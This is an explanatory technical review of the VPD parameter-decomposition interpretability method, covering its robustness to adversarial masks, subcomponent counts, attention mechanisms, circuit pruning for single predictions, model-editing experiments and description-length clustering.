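Random masks seldom hit on the most harmful combinations, which is why VPD also searches for them. To evaluate the finished decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues took 128 texts of 512 tokens each and looked for masks, shared across the texts, that would do as much damage as possible. The longer the search, the worse the result:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the target model |
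|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For scale, Bushnaq and colleagues report that setting all the weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. A more useful comparison is a model that gives every token the same probability, whose divergence from the target model cannot exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size, ln 50,277 ≈ 10.8. By 160 steps, the rebuilt network is therefore much worse than one that guesses at random, because it gives high probability to the wrong tokens. After 20 steps, it could still produce text that made some sense.

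The more important a subcomponent is, the less of it the masks can remove, so they can do damage mostly by removing subcomponents that the decomposition marks as unimportant. Some of the damage may come from the accidental interference described earlier, but the masks had to harm 128 texts at once, so systematic flaws in the decomposition probably contribute too. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a substantially more robust decomposition is possible.

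The count of 205 comes from a decomposition that holds up fairly well under random removals and somewhat under a short search, but fails the any-combination rule under a long search. Nobody knows how many subcomponents would be important in a decomposition that satisfied the rule.

### Does the total grow with the number of parts available?

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether the total depends on the size of the dictionary by running VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. About 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents were alive at the end, whether VPD started with 19,456 or 155,648. The number in use per position and the quality of the output also stayed about the same.

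Transcoders trained on the same model, by contrast, used nearly all their dictionary entries, whether the dictionary had about 4,000 or 32,000. This was true of both per-layer transcoders, which each imitate one MLP layer, and cross-layer transcoders, whose entries can write to several layers at once. Counting alive entries as mechanisms would therefore give a number about eight times as high for the larger dictionary.

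The run at normal capacity was the decomposition described above, but the earlier count was 9,972 alive subcomponents and the capacity test's count was no more than about 7,000. In the earlier count, a subcomponent is alive if its average importance is above one in a million. In the capacity test, it must activate at least once per million tokens. The capacity test's definition seems more lenient, so it should give the higher count. Importance cannot exceed 1, so a subcomponent with an average above one in a million must have some importance on more than one token in a million. The lower count must have another cause, such as a rule that ignores very small importances or a different sample of text.

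Bushnaq and colleagues warn that subcomponents often have tiny, meaningless activations, which makes it hard to choose a cutoff for which ones to count. The total is stable when the dictionary grows, but it is uncertain by almost half because it depends on how a subcomponent qualifies to be counted. It could also change with the strength of the frequency penalty.

VPD could find different subcomponents each time even if the total stays stable. The researchers compared small and large dictionaries by the directions their parts write, counting two parts as a match if the cosine similarity of these directions exceeded 0.5. In the small per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of entries had more than one match in the transcoder eight times as large, a sign of feature splitting. For VPD, also with an eightfold difference in size, the figure was 2.7%.

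That low figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a method that found completely different parts in every run would produce few matches of any kind, including multiple matches. VPD's subcomponents were in fact less similar across dictionary sizes than the transcoders' entries were.

Repeated runs with different random starting points show the same problem. For each subcomponent in one run, Bushnaq and colleagues found the most similar one in another run and averaged the cosine similarities of these pairs. For VPD, the average was 0.52 for the directions that subcomponents read and 0.48 for those they write. For whole subcomponents, which match only if both directions do, it was 0.28. That is well above the 0.01 for untrained subcomponents, but it is about what one would get if little more than a quarter of the subcomponents reappeared exactly and the rest not at all.

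Transcoders trained in the usual way, to imitate each layer's output, scored much higher on the directions they write, at 0.81 for per-layer transcoders and 0.61 for cross-layer ones. When trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, they scored 0.44 and 0.35.

The runs thus find roughly the same number of parts but agree much less on what those parts are. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions instead of a single correct one. If so, the number of parts could still be a real property of the network, just as a plane has two dimensions whichever axes one draws. But the runs could also disagree because training did not find the best solution.

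### Is VPD sparser than a transcoder?

The number of parts in use per position is hard to compare across methods, because a cross-layer transcoder's entry writes to several layers, while VPD needs separate subcomponents for the matrix leading into an MLP layer and the one leading out. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted in three ways: active parts per matrix or transcoder, active parts needed to rebuild one MLP layer's output, and the total number of values in the active parts. They replaced all four MLP layers with each method's reconstruction and measured the increase in cross-entropy. For the same number of active parts, VPD's increase was smaller under all three counts.

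The comparison favored VPD, however, because VPD was trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained only to imitate individual layers. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output as well, VPD no longer had a clear advantage. The transcoders had a different weakness, which depended on the activations they received. During training and testing, a transcoder in a later layer can receive either the target model's original activations or activations that contain errors from earlier transcoders. Researchers can also replace only one layer at a time. The table gives the increase in cross-entropy when the test setup matched the training setup and when it did not.

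| Method | Test matches training | Test differs from training |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on activations with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 (one layer replaced) | 0.56 to 0.99 (all four replaced) |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

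The best transcoders matched or beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for, but most of them failed badly under other conditions. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders in later layers had learned to compensate for errors from earlier ones, so that together they gave the right output without each one imitating its own layer. VPD had roughly the same loss in every test. Its parts are less able to compensate for each other's errors because they come from the target model's own weights and are trained under many different ablations.

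Keeping only VPD's important subcomponents in all 24 matrices raised cross-entropy by 0.23, yet it rose by 0.32 or more here, even though this test was limited to the MLP layers. The two tests probably used different data or procedures, so their figures should not be combined.

The researchers also tested whether the parts respond to recognizable kinds of text. They gave a language model several passages that activate a part and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick out the odd one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. VPD's parts scored poorly when the passages included those with very low importance. With an importance threshold of 0.1, they scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than transcoders trained on the final output. The test measures only whether the passages have something in common, so a part can score well even if its effect on the prediction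 is unclear.

### Attention spread over several heads

The transcoders in these comparisons imitate only MLP layers, whereas VPD can decompose attention matrices in the same way as any others. Bushnaq and colleagues looked most closely at the attention in layer 1, which has six heads. By the same threshold used for the total of 9,972, it has 15 alive subcomponents in the query matrix, 48 in the key matrix, 226 in the value matrix and 97 in the output matrix. A query matrix of this size could read 768 independent directions, but according to the decomposition only 15 matter on this text.

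Many of these subcomponents have recognizable roles. One in the key matrix responds to the word "it", and another to line breaks and the ends of texts. One in the value matrix responds to words about time and place, such as "December" and "South". A few seem to track position instead of meaning and are important mainly at the first few tokens of a text.

The decomposition also splits up the attention scores, the numbers that softmax turns into proportions. Write x for the activations at the current position and y for those at an earlier position, τ tokens back. The score in head h is a sum over all pairs of a query subcomponent q and a key subcomponent k:

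score = Σ over pairs (v_q · x) × (u_q,h · R_τ u_k,h) × (v_k · y)

The first factor measures how strongly the query subcomponent responds at the current position, and the last factor measures how strongly the key subcomponent responds at the earlier position. In the middle factor, u_q,h and u_k,h are the sections of the written directions that belong to head h, and R_τ is a rotation the model uses to account for distance. This factor depends only on the weights and the distance, so researchers can calculate it without any text to see at which distances a query-key pair raises or lowers attention.

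Bushnaq and colleagues used this formula to study how the model attends to the previous token, which many language models do with a specialized head. In this model, head 1 of layer 1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but most other heads in the layer also attend to it noticeably. One query subcomponent, number 316, is important at 96.7% of positions, and one key subcomponent, number 329, is important at 99.8%. In several heads, this pair strongly raises attention to nearby tokens and raises attention to more distant ones weakly or not at all.

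Ablations confirmed its role. Removing query subcomponent 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent did not visibly change average attention. In sample texts, subtracting only this pair's contribution to the attention scores also eliminated attention to recent tokens.

Counting heads would give about five separate mechanisms for this behavior, but VPD finds one pair that largely controls where all the heads attend. The information they then carry forward depends instead on their value and output matrices. There, the heads seem to read largely different information from the tokens they attend to, with overlap close to or below what random matrices would have. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that spreading the behavior over several heads lets the model carry more information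 than a single head could.

Query subcomponent 316 also works with key subcomponent 119 to direct attention to the most recent boundaries in the text, which could help the model close brackets or continue a list. Key subcomponent 119 responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and is important on 16% of tokens. One subcomponent can therefore contribute to several behaviors, depending on what it combines with. The 15 query and 48 key subcomponents can form 720 pairs in each head, so one can't tell from the number of subcomponents how many different things the layer's attention does.

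A third example shows how a subcomponent can respond strongly without being causally important. Query subcomponent 308 responds to most forms of verbs such as "be", "seem" and "appear", but it is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, as in "it is" or "there seems". A query affects attention only when a key matches it, and two key subcomponents provide the match here. One responds to "it", and the other responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Both can detect "it is", so their roles overlap, and it is unclear whether they should count as one mechanism or two.

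The detection is also crude. A verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues think a better model could have learned cleaner detectors, but they do not know whether the crudeness is due to the model's small size or to layer 1 being so early in the network.

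## How many parts does a single prediction depend on?

The language model uses an average of 205 subcomponents at each position in a text. These contribute to its probabilities for all 50,277 possible next tokens and to its predictions at later positions, so explaining why it predicted one particular word should take fewer. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the parts behind single predicted words in a few very short prompts. For each prompt, one way of treating the parts they left out gave a small set, and another gave a set more than ten times as large.

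### Pruning for one word

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the parts responsible, Bushnaq and colleagues keep all the subcomponents fixed and adjust only their causal importances on this prompt. They start from the values that VPD's predictor gives and consider only subcomponents with an importance above zero. At the average rate, there would be about 615 of these over the prompt's three positions. The loss is

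L = β₁ · (−log p(her)) + β₂ · L_importance

where p(her) is the probability that the masked network gives to "her" after "lost". The first term resists cuts that hurt this prediction, and the second pushes importances toward zero. After 2,000 steps, the parts that still have some importance make up the circuit for "her".

The result depends on the masks. In the simplest version, each subcomponent's mask equals its importance, so those with zero importance are absent. The strictest version tests the circuit with both random and adversarial masks. Bushnaq and colleagues also tried random masks alone.

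| Masks used for pruning | Parts kept | p(her), masks equal to importances | p(her), random masks | p(her), adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to importances | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | not reported | not reported | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

With six parts active, the network gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does. But an adversarial search can reduce that probability to almost zero in only four steps by choosing which other parts to switch back on. With 150 parts, the same search leaves the probability at 0.443, still below the full model's 0.586, so even the larger circuit leaves out something that affects the prediction.

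Bushnaq and colleagues object that the small circuits often outperform the target model. This is weak evidence against the small circuits, because the 150-part circuit outperforms the model by even more. Circuits of both sizes overshoot because the loss rewards any increase in the probability of "her", even beyond 0.586. Pruning with KL divergence, which the method also allows, would instead have rewarded matching the model's own probabilities.

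### From princess to prince

Two pathways contribute most to "her" in the 150-part circuit. One carries gender information from "princess" through the MLP in layer 0 to the attention in layer 3, which moves it to the position of "lost". Removing the last subcomponent on this path from the otherwise intact model changes its top prediction to "his". The query and key parts involved are important on almost every token, so the model seems to use a general mechanism for attending to the previous token here. One subcomponent on the path responds to female names and text about women, but also to other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones.

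The other pathway starts at "lost". Parts in layer 0 that respond to verbs feed the MLP in layer 2, which makes a pronoun more likely. One of the layer 2 parts uses context to distinguish verbs from other words. In "I'd like to do something like this", it is fully important on the first "like" and unimportant on the second.

The six-part circuit has four parts from the gender pathway and two from the verb pathway. None of them belongs to a query or key matrix, so without the model's other parts, all attention scores are zero and attention spreads evenly over the three positions. The circuit still receives enough information about "princess" to produce "her", but it lacks the mechanism that directs attention to the previous token in the full model.

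Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with "The prince lost his crown", where the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. Adversarial pruning kept 160 parts, and adversarial masks then reduced the probability to 0.383. Of the 150 parts in the princess circuit, 95 also appear in this one at the same position. Some of this overlap is automatic, since the model computes the same thing at "The" in both prompts. But the shared parts also include the path from "lost" to the pronoun, so the model evidently reuses parts where one would expect it to.

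Pruning without an adversary again kept six parts, none of which are among the six for "princess". Even for "lost", which appears in both prompts, the two small circuits contain different parts of the verb pathway. Someone who had only these circuits could conclude that the model uses entirely separate parts for the two sentences. When a circuit only has to be sufficient, pruning can produce any of several sets of parts, and the resulting circuits can hide what two computations have in common.

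The prince circuit also suggests that the model predicts male pronouns by default. The circuit's gender parts respond in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones, and running the princess prompt with only the circuit's six parts produces "his". The earlier ablation is stronger evidence, because it removed a single female-related part from an otherwise complete model, and the model switched to "his".

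### Closing a bracket

For the prompt "< u , v >", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after "v". Adversarial pruning kept 158 parts, while pruning with masks equal to the importances kept 14. Those 14 also predict the bracket correctly, but they fail completely when an adversary chooses the masks.

These counts are easier to compare than those for "her". In the princess example, the penalty on importance was about 11 times as strong for the six-part circuit as for the 150-part one, which may account for some of the difference. For the bracket, it was only twice as strong for the small circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues also used the same penalty as for the 14-part circuit to prune adversarially for a closing bracket after "u", which the model gives a probability of 0.119, and got 162 parts. So the difference in counts comes mainly from the choice of masks.

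They then removed various parts from the full model, with everything else left in place:

| Parts removed from the full model | Probability of ">" after "v" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.547 |
| One MLP part in layer 3 | 0.158 |
| One MLP part in layer 2 | 0.243 |
| Both of these MLP parts | 0.046 |
| The circuit's attention output parts in layer 1, at "v" | 0.015 |
| The circuit's attention output parts in layer 2, at "v" | 0.02 |
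| The circuit's attention output parts in layer 3, except one | 0.498 |

Without the two MLP parts, the model still predicts a closing symbol, but it shifts probability from the correct one to others, such as a round bracket. Removing the layer 2 attention parts has a similar effect, raising the probability of a closing round bracket from 0.079 to 0.279. This suggests that these parts carry information about which kind of bracket is open.

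Attention in layers 1 and 2 appears to work in sequence. Layer 1 brings information from the opening bracket to "v", partly through the previous-token and text-boundary behaviors described earlier. This information helps trigger a query in layer 2 that specifically matches an opening symbol. The main path that Bushnaq and colleagues describe in the 14-part circuit skips layer 1 attention, although the full model can hardly predict the bracket without that attention.

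They also removed the five attention output parts of layer 1 from the 158-part circuit. With masks equal to the importances, which leaves out all unused parts, the probability of the bracket stayed at about 1.000, as though the five parts did nothing. With adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021, close to the 0.015 that results from an ordinary ablation, in which the five parts are removed from the full model.

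### Sufficient parts and involved parts

An invented example shows how there can be several correct counts of the parts a prediction depends on. Suppose a model scores two possible words, "her" and "the". Part A raises the score for "her" by 3, part B raises the score for "the" by 4, and part C lowers the score for "the" by 4. In the full model, B and C cancel, and "her" has a probability of 95%.

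| Parts present | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 95.3% |
| A only | 95.3% |
| A and B | 26.9% |
| A and C | 99.9% |

The same prediction depends on one, two or three parts under different criteria. A alone is enough to produce the prediction. If the prediction has to survive whenever any of the other parts are switched back on, C also counts, because without it B would change the prediction. B doesn't count under this criterion, since removing it only makes "her" more likely. If the circuit has to preserve the model's probabilities, B counts as well, because removing it gives a KL divergence of 0.14, even though cross-entropy for "her" improves.

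Bushnaq and colleagues explain the gap between 6 and 150 in similar terms. The six parts strongly promote "her", but they don't suppress other computations that would favor different words. That doesn't matter when those computations are absent, but in the full model they are present and something else has to suppress them. An explanation that leaves out that suppression can predict the word correctly but understate how much of the network was involved.

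This is why they doubt most other methods for finding circuits. Researchers have often explicitly aimed for sufficiency. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, describe circuit discovery as finding a sparse subset of components "sufficient for performance" on part of the training data. Their method replaces each removed component with the constant that harms the model's performance least, while VPD's adversary searches for the most harmful masks. Methods like theirs are designed to find small sufficient circuits, so returning one isn't an error, but it would be a mistake to present its size as the number of parts the model used.

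The count also depends on how nodes are removed. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues replaced each removed node's activation with its average value. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* repeated their work and found that setting activations to zero usually produced much smaller circuits with the same accuracy. The post suggests that using averages might have been more faithful, but would have required about 100 nodes instead of about 10 for matching a pronoun to a name.

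That post also supports the broader charge without relying on an adversary. In one of its tasks, the model reads a sentence with two names and must choose the pronoun that matches the first. The two names in the sentences used for pruning always had opposite genders, so a circuit could do just as well by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Pruning the model 100 times from different random starting points produced 77 circuits with a low loss. Many of them gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it can't have been using these circuits' shortcut.

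Some nodes also changed roles after pruning. At the position where the prediction was made, one node tracked the gender of the first name in the pruned network but not in the original. These failures occurred in models trained with Gao and colleagues' method to have very few nonzero weights, so the concern extends beyond VPD's subcomponents. They don't show how common such failures are among methods that choose nodes in other ways. According to the post, circuits built from attributions should be more faithful, because their pruning does not directly optimize the final prediction.

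### Could the larger counts include noise?

Adversarial pruning may instead count too many parts, including some that matter only because an adversary can exploit accidental interference. VPD's evaluation guards against this by sharing masks across many texts, which isn't possible with a single prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore let the adversary choose masks only for the subcomponents that the predictor had already marked as important on the prompt, and give all the others random masks.

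This leaves the adversary hundreds of parts instead of thousands, but hundreds may be enough. Reducing the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.0005 means lowering its log-odds by about 8. If half of the roughly 600 parts on the prompt favored "her" and their effects added up, the average effect would need to be only 0.027, which changes the odds by less than 3%. The six-part circuit may therefore have collapsed because it omits a few strong parts or because it omits many weak ones.

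Bushnaq and colleagues argue that all 150 parts probably play some role, since the optimization would otherwise have discarded them. But the optimization would also keep a part that only protects the prediction against an unlikely combination of masks, and such a part may play hardly any role in the model itself.

The bracket ablations are more informative, because nobody chose masks for them. Removing the five attention output parts in layer 1 nearly eliminates the correct prediction, so they are certainly involved as a group. But removing two of the 158-part circuit's three attention output parts in layer 3 lowers the probability only from 0.547 to 0.498. The circuit seems to include both essential parts and parts that make little difference.

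A part can also be essential without carrying relevant information. The third attention output part in layer 3 works like a constant, and removing it ruins the prediction, probably because it helps set the usual size of the activations. With the layer 1 parts removed, the model's top prediction was that the text had ended, with a probability of only 0.056. This looks more like general disruption than a missing fact about brackets. Similarly, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports that the nodes whose removal did the most damage were often missing from its pruned circuits, and that many of them seemed to have no recognizable role beyond keeping activations in their normal range.

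There is good evidence that small sufficient circuits leave out parts the model needs, but much weaker evidence that predicting "her" involves 150 parts. A longer adversarial search could raise that number, and a search less able to exploit noise could lower it. Removing the 150 parts from the full model one at a time, over many sentences of the same form, would help distinguish systematic contributions from accidents of this prompt. Even the larger circuits contain less than 2% of the roughly 10,000 alive subcomponents, so the model's computation is sparse by either standard, although 150 parts are still a lot to understand for one pronoun.

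### Two sports facts in GPT-2

An experiment with the older method, SPD, found a smaller number of active subcomponents in a larger model. Christensen and Smith applied SPD to GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model, using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found 96 active subcomponents in total, which they describe as a 99% reduction in size from the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues say the experiment covered only part of GPT-2.

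Two subcomponents in the first MLP layer were active only on the basketball player's name, one on "obe" (the model splits "Kobe" into two tokens) and one on "Bryant". Another was active only on "Woods". To test them, Christensen and Smith edited the original weight matrix W:

W ← W − Σ_k (û_kᵀ W v̂_k) û_k v̂_kᵀ

Here, unlike in the earlier formulas, û_k is the direction that subcomponent k reads and v̂_k is the direction it writes, both scaled to length 1. The number in parentheses measures how strongly the entire matrix maps û_k to v̂_k. The edit can therefore remove more than the subcomponent. If the subcomponent contributes 5 to this number and the rest of the matrix contributes 2, the edit removes all 7.

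Suppressing the single direction for "Woods" made "golf" much less likely. For "basketball", the edit worked best when it suppressed the directions for both the first and last names, perhaps because "Kobe" alone suggests the sport, while "Tiger" usually isn't a name. The effects were mostly limited to the intended sentence, and there was little damage on 100 other factual sentences.

The edited model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods". Christensen and Smith conclude that they removed only the link from athlete to sport, which fits earlier findings that language models store the two directions of a fact separately. But the edit may instead have stopped the model from recognizing Woods when his name appears in a prompt, which would also affect other facts about him. The reversed prompt wouldn't reveal this, because the model only has to produce the name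 there. Asking where Tiger Woods was born would be a more useful test.

Christensen and Smith show that a successful edit can be misleading about where a fact is stored. An earlier technique had identified the layers where editing these facts should work, but they could delete the most promising of those layers and the model still predicted "basketball", so the fact could not have been stored there. They propose the first MLP layer instead, but deleting that layer destroys the model, so the same test can't confirm their answer.

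The count of 96 is also hard to interpret. Reproducing only two sentences leaves most of the network unused, so SPD can build a new, simpler mechanism in the spare weights. For example, a few subcomponents in the last layer could output "golf". Christensen and Smith often saw signs of this and added losses that replace only some of the layers at a time, so that an invented mechanism can't rely on the other layers. These losses make such mechanisms harder to form, but the experiment had no adversarial test that might have exposed any that remained.

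Comparing two sentences is also not enough to determine what a subcomponent does. One that is active on "Woods" and not on "Kobe Bryant" might represent the golfer, everybody with that surname, or forests. Christensen and Smith also caution that the count can miss attention heads that still work without any active query or key subcomponents.

### Rewriting one part by hand

If subcomponents are separate mechanisms, it should be possible to change one without affecting the rest of the model's behavior. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this by making their language model turn every emoticon into a surprised face, such as ":o". The model had to predict "o" after the first character of an emoticon but treat colons and equals signs normally everywhere else.

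They found six subcomponents in an MLP matrix of layer 2 that respond to the start of an emoticon, and edited one of them. It reads a direction v and writes a direction u. They kept v and replaced u with a multiple of u_o, the direction that raises the model's score for "o":

W′ = W − (u + α · u_o/‖u_o‖) vᵀ

The number α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because this subcomponent's reading, v·x, is negative at the start of an emoticon. If α is 3, the new part adds 6 units of the "o" direction when the reading is −2 and nothing when the reading is zero.

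For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained low-rank adapters (LoRAs) to make the model predict "o" after the start of an emoticon while changing its other predictions as little as possible. LoRAs are small matrices added to a model's existing weights, and are a standard tool for fine-tuning. They measured side effects by the KL divergence from the original model, both on the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon and on all text where the edited subcomponent is unimportant.

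| Adapter trained on | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects on text in general |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | Smaller than the manual edit's | Not smaller than the manual edit's |
| 947 examples | Smaller than the manual edit's | Smaller than the manual edit's |

With enough data, ordinary training produced a cleaner edit than the manual one. The manual edit did better only against an adapter trained on very little data, and only on text far from emoticons. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this was the first editing technique they tried and that a better choice of direction might avoid disturbing the next layer. They also call the example "cherry picked", because they chose emoticons after seeing that the model had a few subcomponents devoted to them.

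The edit mainly tests the direction that the subcomponent reads. It replaces the direction the subcomponent originally wrote, so the result is little evidence of what the subcomponent used to contribute. In one respect the edit is a harder test than ablation, because a part that is harmless to remove may still do damage when it writes something new. If the subcomponent has a small reading on ordinary text, its original output may make no difference there, but a strong push toward "o" could. Even a moderately clean edit is therefore some evidence that the subcomponent responds selectively to emoticons.

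### Fine-tuning a single number

In a later case study, from 2026, a Goodfire researcher tried a more restricted edit on the same model, using the same decomposition. The researcher multiplied a subcomponent by a number set through training, instead of rewriting the subcomponent. The aim was to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. Success meant raising the cross-entropy on German to about 10.8, the score for guessing uniformly among all tokens, without raising it on English by more than about 0.1.

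The first attempt rescaled 16 subcomponents associated with German. It worked better than adapters when there was very little German training text, but worse as the amount grew. Like the adapters, it also often made the model worse at French, Spanish and Italian. The researcher had accidentally set up the training to protect only English, so nothing discouraged this damage.

The subcomponents' labels, written by a language model, suggested the cause. Most of the 16 labels described foreign languages in general, and only one mentioned German alone. Rescaling only that subcomponent, in a value matrix of layer 3, reached the goal with 4 tokens of German, compared with 32 for adapters. This barely affected French and Spanish but still damaged Italian. The text that activates the subcomponent suggested that it isn't purely German.

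An adapter confined to the same matrix still damaged the other languages, so the better result depended on the particular subcomponent, not just on the matrix. The comparison of 4 tokens with 32 is less fair than it looks because VPD had already processed a lot of German during the decomposition, and the researcher used labels based on that text to help choose the subcomponent. The case study calls this advantage "cheating" in a sense. It didn't test whether editing with sparse autoencoder features would work equally well.

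The best solution gave the subcomponent a negative multiplier, which reversed its effect, rather than a multiplier of zero, which would have removed it. This suggests that removing the subcomponent would have left the model with some ability to predict German, presumably because other parts also contribute. Being able to control the behavior with one number therefore doesn't show that the model implements it with one part.

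### A less favorable editing test

For both the emoticon and German edits, someone first chose subcomponents that had a suitable role. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested edits more systematically in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion weights) and Qwen-3-8B (about 8 billion). They also trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each matrix's output to get features that an edit could target.

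For each target feature, they identified the 1 to 50 subcomponents that seemed to affect it most, deleted them from the matrix, and measured how much every feature changed. The localization score is the target's share of the total change. They divided this score by the score for deleting the same number of randomly chosen subcomponents, so a ratio above 1 means that deleting the selected subcomponents concentrated more of the change on the target than deleting random ones did. The table also includes their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which ties each part of the weights to an activation feature.

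| Model | VPD, ratio to random deletion | ASPD, ratio to random deletion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.9 | 6.7 |

Deleting the chosen VPD parts was no more precise than deleting random ones. When Cao and colleagues targeted several features at once, VPD's ratios were again between 0.4 and 0.9. Even with ASPD, only about 4% of the total change on GPT-2 small fell on the target feature, compared with 1.7% for VPD.

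These results don't directly contradict the successful edits on the small model. Cao and colleagues trained new decompositions of single matrices. On the two larger models, the text that activated VPD's parts was barely more recognizable than chance, so VPD may have failed to find good parts there. The test also judges how precise an edit is by autoencoder features, which suits a method that learns its parts together with such features. A VPD part that has one clear effect on the model's output could still change many of these features.

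Cao and colleagues also tested whether training for ablation makes parts easier to edit. Removing either the ablation losses or the requirement that the parts sum to the weights made one version of VPD less editable, as expected if training for ablation produces separable parts. But even before either was removed, that version's edits were no better than random, or barely better, on all three models. Adding the ablation losses to a transcoder-based method made its edits less precise. Cao and colleagues still think the ablation loss could help in the ideal case, but they are unsure whether parts that can be edited in any combination can be obtained in practice.

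## Is a short list of parts a short explanation?

The language model uses 205 subcomponents per position on average, but this is not yet a count of mechanisms. VPD constrains each subcomponent to have rank one and lie within one matrix, so a mechanism that needs rank ten appears as ten subcomponents, and one that spans three matrices appears as at least three. Grouping subcomponents can therefore lower both the total count and the count per input, as it did in the toy network with a rank-50 block, where 51 subcomponents became two components.

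### When several subcomponents make one mechanism

The bracket circuit contains some likely cases. One subcomponent in the layer 1 value matrix and two in the layer 2 value matrix are important mainly on left angle brackets, and Bushnaq and colleagues treat them as one component. Another component combines four subcomponents that respond to opening brackets, opening quotation marks and the beginnings of links.

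Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that the pieces of a higher-rank mechanism mean nothing individually, because only their sum has to be right. Two runs of VPD could therefore find the same mechanism but split it into different pieces, which might explain why repeated runs found such different subcomponents. If so, grouping the pieces should make the runs agree, but the average similarity between runs was only 0.32 for grouped components, compared with 0.28 for single subcomponents. Either the runs disagree for other reasons, or the grouping is poor.

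### Grouping by description length

VPD groups subcomponents after training, using a cost in bits much like the one behind APD. It first rounds every causal importance above 0.01 up to 1 and the rest down to 0. A group counts as important at a position if any of its subcomponents does. With k groups, the cost is

L = Σᵢ sᵢ (log₂k + α · rᵢ)

where sᵢ is the number of positions at which group i is important and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it.

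Bushnaq and colleagues justify the two terms by imagining two kinds of recipient. One wants descriptions of a whole dataset and already has a dictionary of all the groups, so naming a group takes only log₂k bits. The other wants a description of a single input and has no dictionary, so the message must contain the values of every subcomponent in use. The setting α determines how much the length of the second recipient's message counts. Merging two groups that often occur together means fewer names to send, but the second recipient's message must then describe the whole merged group even when the input uses only one of the two.

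*Clustering Words with the MDL Principle* (1996) gives the standard form of the minimum description length principle, which adds the bits needed to describe the clusters to the bits needed to describe the data using those clusters. Bushnaq and colleagues leave out the first term, the description of the dictionary, because the dictionary has to be sent only once and so adds few bits per input when the dataset is large.

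The procedure starts with each subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time. At each step, it ranks all possible merges by how much they would lower the cost and picks one at random, strongly favoring those near the top. It picks the best merge about 18% of the time and one of the best five about 63% of the time. This randomness helps it avoid poor groupings that no single merge would improve. The procedure continues until one group remains, then returns to the point where further merging began to raise the cost.

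Take two subcomponents that are each important at s positions, and let q be the share of those positions at which the other is important too. The costs are

separate: 2s(log₂k + α)

merged: (2 − q)s(log₂k + 2α)

Merging is cheaper if α is below (log₂k / 2) · q/(1 − q). (The general merging formula printed in the paper uses the number of positions where both groups are important, but this rule requires the number where at least one is.)

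Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so naming one takes 10 bits. Six of the subcomponents form three pairs, with an overlap q of 30% in the first pair, 60% in the second and 90% in the third. Subcomponents from different pairs never occur together.

| α | Overlap needed for a merge | Groups formed from the six subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 3 |
| 5 | 50% | 4 |
| 20 | 80% | 5 |
| 100 | 95% | 6 |

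The same six subcomponents can count as anything from three to six mechanisms.

This example treats the length of a name as fixed. In the full formula, each merge removes an entry from the dictionary and makes every name slightly shorter, so merging unrelated subcomponents can shorten the total description. With about 10,000 groups and 205 in use per position, removing one entry saves about 0.03 bits per position. Merging two subcomponents that never occur together adds 2fα bits per position, where f is the share of positions at which each is important. The merge therefore shortens the description if f is below about 1.5% at α = 1, or below 0.15% at α = 10. The average f for alive subcomponents is 2.1%, but a few that are important almost everywhere raise the average, so many must be rarer. If α is low, the groups could include collections of rare, unrelated parts.

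Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully. They found most subcomponents fairly easy to interpret without grouping and seldom used the groups in their analyses. They caution that their components may not be the best possible.

### What joint use can miss

The clustering compares importances only at the same position in the text, so it can split mechanisms whose parts act at different positions. Bushnaq and colleagues give induction heads as an example. In the toy induction transformer described earlier, the parts of each step act at different tokens, so no group would correspond to either step, and one group would combine the query of the first step with the key of the second.

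Parts that are important almost everywhere cause the opposite problem, because they occur together whether or not they are related. In the comments on Bushnaq and colleagues' announcement of VPD, one of the developers conceded that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if all of them were used at every position. In theory, VPD should still separate two frequently used circuits unless they are always used at the same time. Grouping by joint use would then count them as one mechanism, even if one tracked grammar and the other tracked open brackets.

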